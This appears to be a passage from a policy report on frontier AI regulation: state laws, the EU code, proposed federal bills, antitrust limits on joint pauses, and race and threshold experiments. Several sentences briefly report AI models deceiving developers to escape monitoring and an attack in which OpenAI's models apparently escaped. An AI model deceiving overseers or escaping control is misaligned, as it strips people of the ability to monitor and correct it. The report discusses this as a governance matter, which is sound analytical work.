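The 2025 clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards when a rival's are weak, whereas the common standards in the proposal would require the rival to raise its own. According to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, OpenAI wrote that such standards are needed so that progress does not put "those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage". NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI described its September pause as having a "real competitive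 cost" and said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards.

OpenAI promised to publish its perplexity figures over time even though they are commercially sensitive. That would give outsiders an early sign of how fast its models are improving, whether or not rivals do the same. The company also said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every leading developer should be willing to make the same commitment. It did not explain what role governments would have, or what would happen to a developer that passed a threshold without adequate safeguards.

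## Laws and agreements meant to hold AI developers to their risk findings

Existing laws deal with a simpler case than OpenAI's proposal for common standards does. They cover a developer whose managers want to go ahead even though its own assessment calls for restraint. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to follow their own frontier safety frameworks, and most leading developers have promised the European Union something similar. But all four arrangements let developers rewrite their frameworks. An American fisheries council, by contrast, can't change the rule that stops it from exceeding its scientists' catch limit.

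### When managers want to go ahead

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The law doesn't set capability thresholds or safeguards itself. The framework must describe how developers set the thresholds, which safeguards they apply, and how they review both before releasing a model or using it extensively themselves.

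Suppose a company's framework forbids the release of any model that can help novices make a biological weapon unless its filters stop 99% of dangerous requests. A new model has this ability, but its filters stop only 95%. If managers release it anyway, they break the law, and the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million. But they can comply by lowering the requirement to 95% before the release. The company then has 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification, so customers could be using the model for weeks before outsiders learn of the change. The company must still publish a summary of its risk assessment by the day of release.

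SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. When nobody can quantify a risk, many different statements about it are reasonable, so a developer could probably interpret ambiguous test results optimistically without breaking the law.

The law was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. It requires only that developers publish a justification for such a change.

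The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains almost the same duty to follow a framework and the same freedom to rewrite it. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, after an amendment that the governor signed in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they operate a frontier model in the state, but the statement mainly covers who owns the company and whom to contact, not whether the model is safe. The Illinois General Assembly copied most of this in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and added a yearly audit.

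Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter*, a signatory may develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model until it has reduced the risks. The state laws require a developer to stop only if its own framework requires it to.

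Signatories choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, but they have to define measurable levels of capability and leave a safety margin in case tests mislead or safeguards fail. The code also recognises the precautionary principle for risks that scientists lack the data to assess fully. A framework must remain "state-of-the-art", so a company that cut its standards far below its rivals' might breach the code. But if every developer lowered its standards, the state of the art might fall too.

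Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign any of it. Companies that do not sign must still obey the AI Act, but they can show compliance in other ways.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
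|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 | Enforcement of the AI Act's rules since August 2026 |
| Must developers follow their own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they signed |
| May they rewrite it? | Yes, publishing reasons within 30 days | Yes, publishing reasons within 30 days | Yes, publishing reasons within 30 days | Yes, sending the new version and reasons to the EU's AI Office within five business days |
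| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside checks | None required | None required | Yearly audit | Outside evaluators, or a justification for having none |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | Yes | Lists non-retaliation as a sign of a healthy culture |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of yearly worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

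### Incidents, audits and whistleblowers

The three states define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report any such catastrophe, as well as any injury or death caused by theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model. They must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it.

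The attack on Hugging Face caused no known injuries, so it would count only if OpenAI's models had deceived the company in this way, not merely escaped. The EU code covers such an attack much more clearly, because it requires a first report within five days of any serious cybersecurity breach. Disasters often follow years of smaller failures. Under a definition like the states', NASA would not have had to report the damaged O-rings on its early shuttle flights, since nobody was hurt.

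Illinois's auditors will see unredacted documents and must have no financial interest in the developer. They will report whether the developer has followed the law, not whether its models are safe, so a developer that properly published a lower standard would pass. But an auditor might catch managers who had secretly ignored a finding, or safeguards that had stopped working, as Anthropic's filters had on its contractors' platforms.

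California and Illinois protect employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. These employees may report to the authorities, or to a manager who can act, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a "specific and substantial danger" of catastrophe. In California, if an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway, but it does not have to prove that its model is safe.

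Roger Boisjoly could not quantify his fears about Challenger's seals, so he might have struggled to show a specific and substantial danger. An employee in his position would find it easier to report that managers had broken the company's framework, unless the managers had already rewritten it.

New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. In Europe, people who work for or with a developer can write anonymously to the AI Office through a secure inbox, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

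### Eight minutes of revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is about $185 million a day, enough to cover a $1 million fine in eight minutes and a $3 million fine in 23 minutes. New York originally planned fines of $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. At the same rate, Anthropic's revenue would have covered the $30 million fine in less than four hours.

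The EU's maximum fine, 3% of yearly revenue, is much larger. If Anthropic earned $17 billion every quarter, that fine would be about $2 billion, or 11 days' revenue.

A fine deters a company if the expected penalty exceeds what the company gains by going ahead. Suppose a six-week delay would cost a company 1% of its revenue over those weeks (the 1% is invented). Avoiding the delay would save it about $78 million, so a single $1 million fine would not change its managers' decision even if they were certain the company would have to pay. A $2 billion fine would outweigh the gain if the chance of paying it were more than about 4%. The state laws must therefore rely mainly on publicity. A company could lose customers and employees if a court ruled that it broke its own safety rules, but managers in a close race may accept that.

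Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission can also restrict access to a model. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system until its provider proves compliance could hurt more than a fine.

### Enforcement so far

The New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect yet. In Europe, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, less than a month after it gained the power to enforce the rules. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set of requests went to some of the most advanced developers and concerned safety, security and outside evaluation. The Commission has not named these developers. If their answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself.

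The Commission is also under political pressure. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies when the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. SaferAI and other groups urged the Commission to use its new powers early, because they expected the first three to six months to influence enforcement for years.

California has gone further, though under older laws. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI on 1 October (California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company over the Hugging Face attack, alleging a public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make the company give up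 any profits from the risky ones (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

These remedies are much stronger than SB 53's fines, but Bonta has to prove his case to a judge, and he sued only after an attack.

California also has a lot of money at stake. AI companies there attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. But Bonta is elected separately from the governor and does not run the state's finances, so he has less of a conflict of interest than the Dutch ministry had over Groningen's gas.

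### Proposals to let a regulator block a model

Members of the US Congress have put forward three major proposals that would let the federal government block dangerous models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. None had become law by early December 2026.

Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own bill, which Politico published in October. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthropic's bill would have overridden some state laws, but the company conceded that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

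| Proposal | Who has to prove what | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | The developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model | Enough to satisfy the regulator |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | The government must find a model dangerous to block it | No binding federal safety standard to measure the model against |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The government must find a model dangerous to block it, with its own evaluators inside companies | A finding of danger, though the government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow |
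| Anthropic's leaked draft | The government must persuade a court | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Amodei's essay on AI policy | The government decides after a mandatory outside test | An "unacceptable" risk in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research |

Only the MONITOR Act clearly puts the burden of proof on the developer. If tests are inconclusive, a regulator could withhold approval under that bill but would have trouble justifying a ban under the others. The SAFE AI Act would partly make up for this by holding developers liable when their models act against third parties in ways nobody intended. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful, but the company can't pay for a catastrophe whose damages exceed its assets. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to start.

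Anthropic's leaked draft set the highest threshold. The Dutch mining regulator could not have met it in January 2013, because its own analysts thought a very strong earthquake was unlikely in the next year. But a danger can be serious enough to justify restraint even if it is not imminent.

The leaked draft was also weaker than the proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, because its evaluators needed no licence. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he suggested that a government agency, or private organisations it had authorised and inspected, should test models. He compared advanced models to aircraft, but an aircraft manufacturer must show that a design is safe before it can carry passengers. Under his proposal, the government would have to determine that a model's risks were unacceptable to block it, so a model whose safety was in doubt could still be sold.

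In November 2026 Amodei outlined five principles for legislation:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators embedded in companies
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors
- pacing the most advanced AI development

A speed limit on AI progress could require a regulator to prove that models were improving too fast, rather than that a particular model was dangerous. Even that is hard to prove. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was too uncertain to show whether the pace of progress had doubled, so if the limit were a doubling, the outcome would again depend on who had the burden of proof.

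### Capture, China and competence

Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei wants rules that suit Anthropic, since they would require its rivals to adopt tests and audits it already uses. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions. A speed limit on AI development could also protect whichever company was ahead when the limit took effect.

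Karpf also objects to embedded evaluators. He argues that bank supervisors have influence because governments require banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill, and earn a fraction of what its engineers earn, to eventually apply for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed.

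This is a good argument against relying on voluntary evaluators. It also applies in part to Illinois, where developers will choose and pay their own auditors. It is much weaker against evaluators who work for the government, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, though higher salaries would tempt them too.

A regulator can also be too close to an industry because of its place in government. All three federal proposals would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which promotes American business. Japan's nuclear regulator was in a similar position before the Fukushima disaster.

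Competition with China is the usual argument against any approval process, because American rules would not slow Chinese developers' work at home. A 27-day review, as long as OpenAI spent on Astra, would use up 7% to 15% of the American lead, which Amodei estimates at 6 to 12 months. Several such reviews in a row could use up much of it. Developers could preserve the lead by working on the next model during reviews, but that would leave any danger inside the company unaddressed.

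Regulators may also lack the knowledge to judge the models. Amodei acknowledges that they often have too little information, which can make rules both burdensome and ineffective. In a statement published with the EU code's safety chapter, the experts who led its drafting wrote that the AI Office had exceptional staff but too few of them, and that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier. They wanted 100 people in its safety unit and better pay to attract them.

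Putting the burden of proof on developers reduces what a regulator has to discover, but the regulator still has to check what it receives, as the manipulated earthquake data at Hamaoka showed. An AI regulator would need staff or authorised evaluators who can repeat a developer's tests.

### Why developers can't simply agree to slow down

Developers that are unwilling to pause alone could each promise to pause if the others do, but US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit their output. A company can delay a model on its own, as Anthropic has done, without breaking antitrust law, but a court may treat an agreement between two companies to delay their models like an agreement between two factories to cut production.

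Safety is not an easy defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The countries that fish mackerel can lawfully negotiate a joint cut in their catch because they are governments.

In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said safety work did not need to wait for one, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The suit may well fail, because leaders can publicly support a slowdown without agreeing with each other to carry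 one out. But it gives company lawyers a reason to discourage private talks about pauses.

In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reported that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Executives allowed to discuss delays could abuse an exemption by also discussing prices. Guidance might make clear that companies can share test results and incident reports but not launch dates. But it would not stop customers from suing, and sharing test results is still far from a joint pause. A law that slowed every developer would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another.

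The international and White House agreements of 2026 do much less than that. Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence "advocated" steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators across the industry, but this does not oblige any developer to take them. The White House has also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help the two governments respond to an accident but would not limit what either country's developers build.

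Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Call has no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so a company could sign it and still release a model even if its own tests gave it reason to hold the model back.

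## Experiments, models and false alarms

The Paris Call sets no common limit on risk, which laboratory experiments suggest is a serious weakness. Groups usually avoid a shared disaster when everyone knows exactly where the danger begins, but cooperation collapses when they know only roughly.

### Paying to avert a shared loss

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, divided 400 students at a German university into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips and another €20 that they could lose but not spend. They could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip the group bought earned each member €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost between €10 and €20.

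The students first proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips themselves, but neither was binding. Then they all bought chips at the same time. If the threshold or the loss was uncertain, a computerised spinning wheel set it afterwards. Ten groups played each version.

| What players knew | Chips needed | Loss per player | Average chips bought | Groups that averted disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
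| The threshold and the loss | 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| The threshold, but only a range for the loss | 150 | €10–20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The loss, but only a range for the threshold | 100–200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Only a range for each | 100–200 | €10–20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Sixteen of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold bought so few chips that disaster was certain. The other four each had a 7% to 20% chance of avoiding it, but none did.

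The threshold matters so much because it determines what a chip is worth to its buyer. When the group needs exactly 150 chips, the obvious plan is for everyone to buy 15, and a player who saves €1 by buying 14 loses €15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip after the hundredth lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, and the €0.05 that every chip earns brings the chip's value to €0.20. The same chip is worth €2 to the group. So the group does best by buying 200 chips, but no player gains by paying €1 for a chip.

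Uncertainty about the threshold also made pledges less reliable. When players knew the threshold, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When they did not, about four in five bought fewer than they had pledged. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have this effect. Negotiators may therefore not need to agree on how bad a disaster would be, as long as they agree on the threshold that triggers it.

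Barrett and Dannenberg didn't mention the climate to the students, and they name fishery quotas as another example of the problem. Countries that negotiate over mackerel also face an unknown threshold, because the stock may collapse if it falls below a certain size. But those countries can bargain every year and threaten each other with trade measures, which the students could not do. The students did know that every threshold between 100 and 200 was equally likely, which made their task easier. In Knight's terms they faced risk, and similar experiments have found that groups do particularly badly when they don't know the probabilities either.

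### How narrow the range must be

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, worked out how precise the threshold has to be. A €1 chip really costs its buyer €0.95, because €0.05 comes back. If the possible thresholds span R chips, one more chip lowers the chance of losing €15 by 1/R. Buying it therefore pays only if

15 / R ≥ 0.95, or R ≤ 15.8.

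They compared five ranges, with ten groups of ten in each.

| Possible thresholds | Value to the buyer of avoiding the loss, per chip | Groups that made sure of averting disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | €15 for the last chip needed | 8 |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 4 |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | 0 |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | 0 |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | 0 |

In the 145–155 version, the other six groups still had at least a 30% chance of escaping. The first and last rows match the 2012 results, so they may describe the same groups.

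Cutting the range from 100 chips to 20 removed four-fifths of the uncertainty but didn't save any groups. Although players bought more chips as the range narrowed, they didn't buy enough until it was very narrow. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that each new study of a danger will make restraint a little easier.

In real life, better information usually arrives after people have already started behaving badly. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment on such late warnings with 240 people in groups of six. Each person had $40 and could contribute up to $4 in each of ten rounds. If a group's total fell short of the threshold, its members lost 90% of what they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and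 in round six some of these groups received a warning that narrowed the range.

Nine of the ten groups that knew the threshold reached $120, compared with three of the ten that received no further information. Only four groups reached it after a warning that narrowed the range to $84–156, but seven did after one that narrowed it to $108–132. The narrow warning clearly increased contributions, but with so few groups, the rise from three successes to seven could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups with the narrow warning reached $132, although that would have made them completely safe and cost just $22 per person.

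### When extinction is profitable

The Canadian mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973 that even a sole owner who knows everything about a fish stock may make the most money by catching every fish. In the simplest version of his model, the price stays the same however many fish the owner sells, and catching fish costs almost nothing even when few are left. The owner cares only about profit and can put the money in a bank, so the owner leaves fish in the sea only if the stock grows at least as fast as the money would.

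Suppose an unfished stock weighs 100,000 tonnes, each tonne earns €1,000 and the interest rate is 8%. A small stock grows at a yearly rate r, and growth slows as the sea fills up:

yearly growth = r × stock × (1 − stock / 100,000).

The stock grows fastest at 50,000 tonnes, and at that size the owner can catch r × 25,000 tonnes a year forever. The owner can either sell the whole stock and live on the interest, or sell half and live on the interest from that sale plus the yearly catch.

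| | Slow-growing fish (r = 5%) | Fast-growing fish (r = 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sell everything | €8 million a year | €8 million a year |
| Sell half, then fish sustainably | €4 million + €1.25 million = €5.25 million | €4 million + €10 million = €14 million |

The owner of the slow-growing fish earns most by wiping them out, while the owner of the fast-growing fish earns most by keeping a stock somewhat smaller than the one that gives the largest catch. This most profitable stock is 50,000 × (1 − 8/40) = 40,000 tonnes, and it shrinks towards zero as the interest rate approaches r.

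Most real fish stocks have some protection, because scarce fish usually cost more to catch and the owner stops fishing when the cost exceeds the price. Fish that crowd together as their numbers fall, as northern cod did, lose much of this protection. Selling many fish at once would also lower the price, which gives the owner a reason to spread out sales.

Clark's model shows the danger of relying on information alone. An owner who plans to fish out a stock will not change that plan when scientists predict that the stock will disappear. Somebody else has to make the owner take into account the losses of people who depend on the fish or want them to exist.

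### The ratchet

In 1993 the ecologists Donald Ludwig, Ray Hilborn and Carl Walters described in the journal *Science* how an industry can become too large for its resource without anyone planning it. In good years, companies buy boats and build processing plants. When catches return to normal, the companies and their workers ask the government for help, and it gives them subsidies because so many jobs are at stake. The subsidies keep the extra boats fishing, so the fleet does not shrink in bad years.

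For example, suppose 100 boats each need to catch 1,000 tonnes a year to pay their debts, and the stock can support a catch of 100,000 tonnes a year. The stock then supports 130,000 tonnes for several years, and the fleet grows to 130 boats. When the catch the stock can support falls back to 100,000 tonnes, the fleet still needs 130,000. If subsidies keep every boat in business, the next run of good years adds boats to a fleet that is already too big.

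Northern cod fits the pattern, because the province licensed new plants and helped fishermen buy boats while catches were rising. The ratchet also explains why warnings so often come when the industry can least afford a cut. Scientists see a stock shrinking in bad years, when the industry has the most debt.

Ludwig and his colleagues argued from history, without equations or a prediction of how fast overfishing should grow. Their argument assumes that nobody limits investment in good years and that governments rescue companies in bad ones. A government that issued no new licences during a boom would stop the ratchet before any scientist had to warn of a collapse.

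### A race with a shared disaster

The best-known model of competition in AI comes from *Racing to the Precipice*, by the Oxford researchers Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus s, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

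A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Teams' capabilities are random and spread evenly between 0 and μ, so when μ is small, cutting corners matters more than skill.

Suppose at first that no team knows how capable anyone is. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But if it was going to win anyway, which happens one time in n, it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

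s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

With μ = 1, the chance of disaster is as follows.

| Teams | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win and so has less reason to worry about the safety of its own AI.

When everyone's capabilities are public, the danger depends on how close the race is. The leader's safety level is then its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, e. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1, the second team could beat a leader whose safety level was 0.3 by choosing a level just under 0.2. It would prefer that almost 20% chance of success to losing, which gets it nothing. The leader therefore has to lower its safety to 0.1, where the rival could catch up only by taking no precautions. The chance of disaster is then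 90%, compared with 50% if the lead were 0.5.

These numbers are so high partly because the teams have little to lose. At an enmity of 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as the end of the world. The teams also choose only once, so they can't slow down together or respond when a rival speeds up. Most of the recent disputes are about these two assumptions.

### Whether rivals must race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a bleaker model, in which the shared disaster drops out of each side's decision, leaving only the fear of coming second. This makes sense if the danger is the same whoever gets there first, because a side that holds back does not escape it. But if slowing down makes the disaster less likely, it should still affect each side's decision.

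*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, models a race in which states can pause and a disaster can be worse than victory is good. It assumes a 15% chance of catastrophe for a state that races and none for one that pauses. If a state thinks the catastrophe would be bad enough, pausing is in its own interest even when its rival races. If the perceived harm is somewhat smaller, each state prefers to pause only if the other does, so the outcome depends on trust. If it is smaller still and the two states are nearly level, both race. The result therefore depends on what governments believe about the danger, which they have no agreed way to measure. Two of the paper's seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe, but the reasoning does not rely on their sympathies. *Against racing to AGI*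 (2025) argues that racing also makes the opponent more likely to race, so even a state that cares only about its own position may lose by racing.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the firms face a risk of disaster whenever the leading model is ahead of it. As an invented example, suppose that racing at top speed raises a firm's profit by 20% a year, its rival's racing lowers it by 10%, and safety research advances at half that speed. If both firms slow down to match safety research, each gives up 10% and regains 5% from its rival's slowdown, for a net loss of 5% a year. A firm that slows down alone loses the full 10%.

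If the yearly risk of racing is below 5%, the firms race. Above 10%, permanent racing is no longer stable, because even a firm with a reckless rival gains by slowing down for a while. Between 5% and 10%, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. But they have to know roughly what the risk is, and a firm that believes it is 3% will race even if it is actually 8%.

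The two models also differ on how information affects safety. Armstrong and colleagues find that the race is safest when no team knows how capable anyone is. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. The second result seems more relevant to AI companies, which watch and react to one another. It supports the case for outside evaluators who can see AI models before release.

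Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much competition affects the speed and risk of AI development. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing developers complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint interests, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance of catastrophe.

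The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of competition so that the developers would choose that speed. The model therefore can't be evidence that they will race that fast, but it can be used to compare policies. It suggests that restraint by one developer achieves much less than a rule for all developers. But in the main version, when one developer slows down, its rivals also slow down a little, so restraint by one developer still lowers the total risk, contrary to Anthropic's argument against pausing alone. Gan notes that rivals could respond differently if the prize worked differently.

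People do not always behave like the players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of volunteers ran a race in which a safe move took them forward one step and an unsafe move one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more, but they raised the chance that the winner would suffer a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, people did not play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and those who disliked risk did not play more safely than others.

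The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that the odds of a player making an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had made one. People who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was weaker and depended on the method of analysis. The researchers found these patterns after their predictions had failed, so the patterns need to be tested again. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment cannot show how people would treat a disaster that hits everyone.

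### Looking for false alarms

The models explain why people might ignore good warnings, but not how often warnings are good. Industry representatives were invited to suggest cases of needless precaution for *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a European Environment Agency collection on neglected dangers, but no suitable ones emerged. Hansen and Tickner later searched for such cases in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

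They collected 88 alleged false alarms, mostly from a few books and articles by critics of regulation. They confirmed a false alarm only if a regulator had acted against a suspected danger and scientists could later say with high confidence (at least 67%) that the danger did not exist. They relied on reviews by international bodies where possible, then national reviews, then individual studies.

| How they classified the case | Cases | Example |
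|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the danger | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Avoiding one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| Confirmed false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

In 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at an American army base, and one died. The US government decided to vaccinate the whole population, and about 40 million people got the vaccine. No epidemic followed. By December, doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, and six of the patients had died. The disease was more common among vaccinated people.

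The other three confirmed cases did less harm. The United States required warning labels on saccharin because it caused cancer in rats, but the mechanism turned out not to apply to humans. The United States also withdrew approval for irradiated bacon in 1968, although later reviews found irradiated food safe to eat. In 1971 it had farmers plant extra maize in case a plant disease returned in force, but the disease did not.

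Even the swine flu decision may have been reasonable. The programme cost roughly $225 million, including lawsuits, while the flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the country $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented a loss of that size, the programme was worth its cost as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 6%. Scientists had never seen a new strain appear without a major epidemic following, so they had good reason to think the chance was higher. But one adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. Others thought distribution would then take too long, as it had in 1957. The adviser's plan would have kept the choice open and, as it turned out, avoided the deaths.

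### Why four out of 88 is not an error rate

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them should not stop governments from taking precautions. Their figures support only the narrower conclusion that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable. To learn how often precaution is mistaken, they would have needed to sample from all precautionary rules, including those no critic had complained about.

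The share of false alarms also depends heavily on the unsettled cases. Among the 64 cases that they classified as real, unsettled or false, the share is 6% if every unsettled danger proves real and 56% if none does. Their definition also leaves out alarms that did harm without leading to regulation. Fewer British parents had their children vaccinated after the MMR vaccine scare, but the scare does not count as a false alarm because health authorities kept recommending the vaccine.

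The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made a more basic objection in 2007, after Hansen and colleagues first published the classification. He argued that their criteria could label a danger as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the full list so that others could do so. Their claim that all four false alarms encouraged useful research is a weak defence of precaution, because the money would probably have produced something useful elsewhere.

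Overrides that end well are even harder to find. Suppose officials override 1,000 warnings, and 2% of these decisions end in disaster. If every disaster leads to an inquiry but only 1% of the other cases leave a good record, historians will find 20 disasters and about ten harmless overrides. Two-thirds of the known cases will have ended badly, although only 2% of all overrides did.

In the famous cases, people sometimes overrode warnings without harm before the disaster, though that does not make their decisions good ones. Lawrence Mulloy waived his own launch constraint for six shuttle flights, and all six landed safely. The mackerel catch limit for 2026 exceeded the scientific advice, and the advised catch for the following year doubled.

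To estimate the cost of precaution fairly, researchers would have to start with a list of warnings compiled before anyone knew how they would turn out. For each one, they would need the experts' original advice, how confident the experts were, what officials decided and why. They would then have to estimate what restraint cost, minus whatever people earned or saved by doing something else. For warnings that officials heeded, they would also have to estimate what would have happened otherwise, perhaps by comparing similar places that made different choices.

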